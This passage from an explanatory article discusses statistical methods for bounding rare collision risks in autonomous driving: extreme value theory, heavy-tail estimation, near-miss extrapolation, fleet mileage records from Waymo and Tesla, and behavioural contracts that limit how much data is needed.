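Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the radius. They split the allowed failure probability between the chance that the interval is wrong and the chance that a new error exceeds the radius. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases, the most cautious version met its target in nearly every setting down to δ = $10^{-5}$. But with 1,000 cases and δ = $10^{-5}$, its calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions. The method lacks the exact guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, because the Pareto formula is only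 an approximation for finite data. Pasche and colleagues applied it to river floods, not traffic. Using 10,000 pedestrians to reach δ = $10^{-8}$ would mean extrapolating a hundred times further beyond the data than in their hardest simulation.

Heavy tails make such estimates especially unreliable. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the probability that a sum of many random quantities exceeds a high level. With light tails, the sum exceeds that level because many terms are slightly larger than usual, a pattern that moderate amounts of data capture. With heavy tails, the cause is usually a single enormous term. A pedestrian who drifts into the lane over many small steps resembles the light-tailed case, and one who suddenly dashes resembles the heavy-tailed case. If the recordings contain no dash, a model built directly from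 them gives a dash almost no probability. In the heavy-tailed experiments, resampling the data vastly understated the uncertainty even when the sample size approached $1/p$. Extreme value theory helped somewhat but could add bias. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, published in 2025, proves that under certain conditions a class of estimators can't capture extreme events missing from the data.

Traffic researchers apply the same theory to near misses. They choose a measure such as time to collision, fit a distribution to its most dangerous values, and extrapolate to a crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues did this with sensor recordings from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so this method needs far less driving than counting crashes does.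 But it assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which seems reasonable for drivers who brake late but less so for a driver who has fallen asleep and doesn't brake at all.

In research on "long-tail" forecasting, *SAIL* (2026) and *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) score how unusual or risky a trajectory is so that forecasters can learn to handle unusual or risky ones better. This may prevent collisions, but it doesn't establish how often the remaining failures occur.

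### What driverless mileage can show

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026, about ten times the 42 million km in the calculation for one fixed bound at $10^{-8}$. According to El Español, the fleet adds some 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers another 42 million km roughly every seven weeks.

The company's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or $6 \times 10^{-8}$ per window at 50 km/h. The figures for serious crashes imply about three over the whole distance. If crashes are independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious crashes is about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ per window. The record therefore supports a serious-crash rate below $10^{-8}$ per window, which no fleet could have shown with the mileage of 2021.

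This evidence is about whole vehicles on urban streets. A cautious planner can compensate for a poor forecast, so the record doesn't certify the forecasts. The vehicles' software also changed over the several years in which the record accumulated, and a strict test of a new version would have to start from zero. Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself, but the insurers' research institute IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to Clubic, Waymo still has too few miles for separate statistics on fatal crashes.

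Other fleets have less evidence. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that in December 2026 Tesla claimed 10 million miles for its robotaxis, and notes that this may include supervised driving. Even without a single failure, that distance would support a risk bound no lower than about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

No single fleet is close to driving a trillion kilometres, and Waymo would need about 3,000 years at its present rate. But American drivers cover about five times that distance every year, so the obstacle is that nobody records most of that driving. A car's sensors also capture many other road users at once, so each kilometre driven gives several trajectories.

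### Rules of behaviour instead of probabilities

Cheng and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour partly through the rules people follow when they interact, such as signalling what they intend to do, instead of treating it purely as a random process. Engineers could write these rules as assume-guarantee contracts, in which each road user keeps to certain limits provided that the others do too. In their example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. A learned model would predict what the driver will probably do, and the contract would exclude the dangerous exceptions. The merging car could then plan for every path the contract allows, without estimating the probability that the driver will deliberately hit it.

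One objection to relying on a contract is that people break rules. If a claimed collision risk of $10^{-8}$ depends on a contract, collisions caused by breaches must be at least that rare, and showing this also requires evidence. A contract may settle who is to blame for a crash, but settling blame doesn't make the crash less likely. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a reasonable breach, in which a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

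Contracts could still reduce the amount of data required. Because each rule is fixed in advance and applies in many situations, engineers can test it on all their recordings together. Suppose drivers break the merging rule in one window in 100,000. Ten million windows, or 1.4 million km, would contain about 100 breaches, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. If the car avoids a collision in 99.9% of breaches, the resulting risk is $10^{-8}$ per window. Engineers could check the 99.9% figure by staging breaches on a test track instead of waiting for them on the road. About 3,000 staged breaches without a collision would be enough. The estimate could be wrong if the staged breaches don't resemble the ones that real drivers commit.
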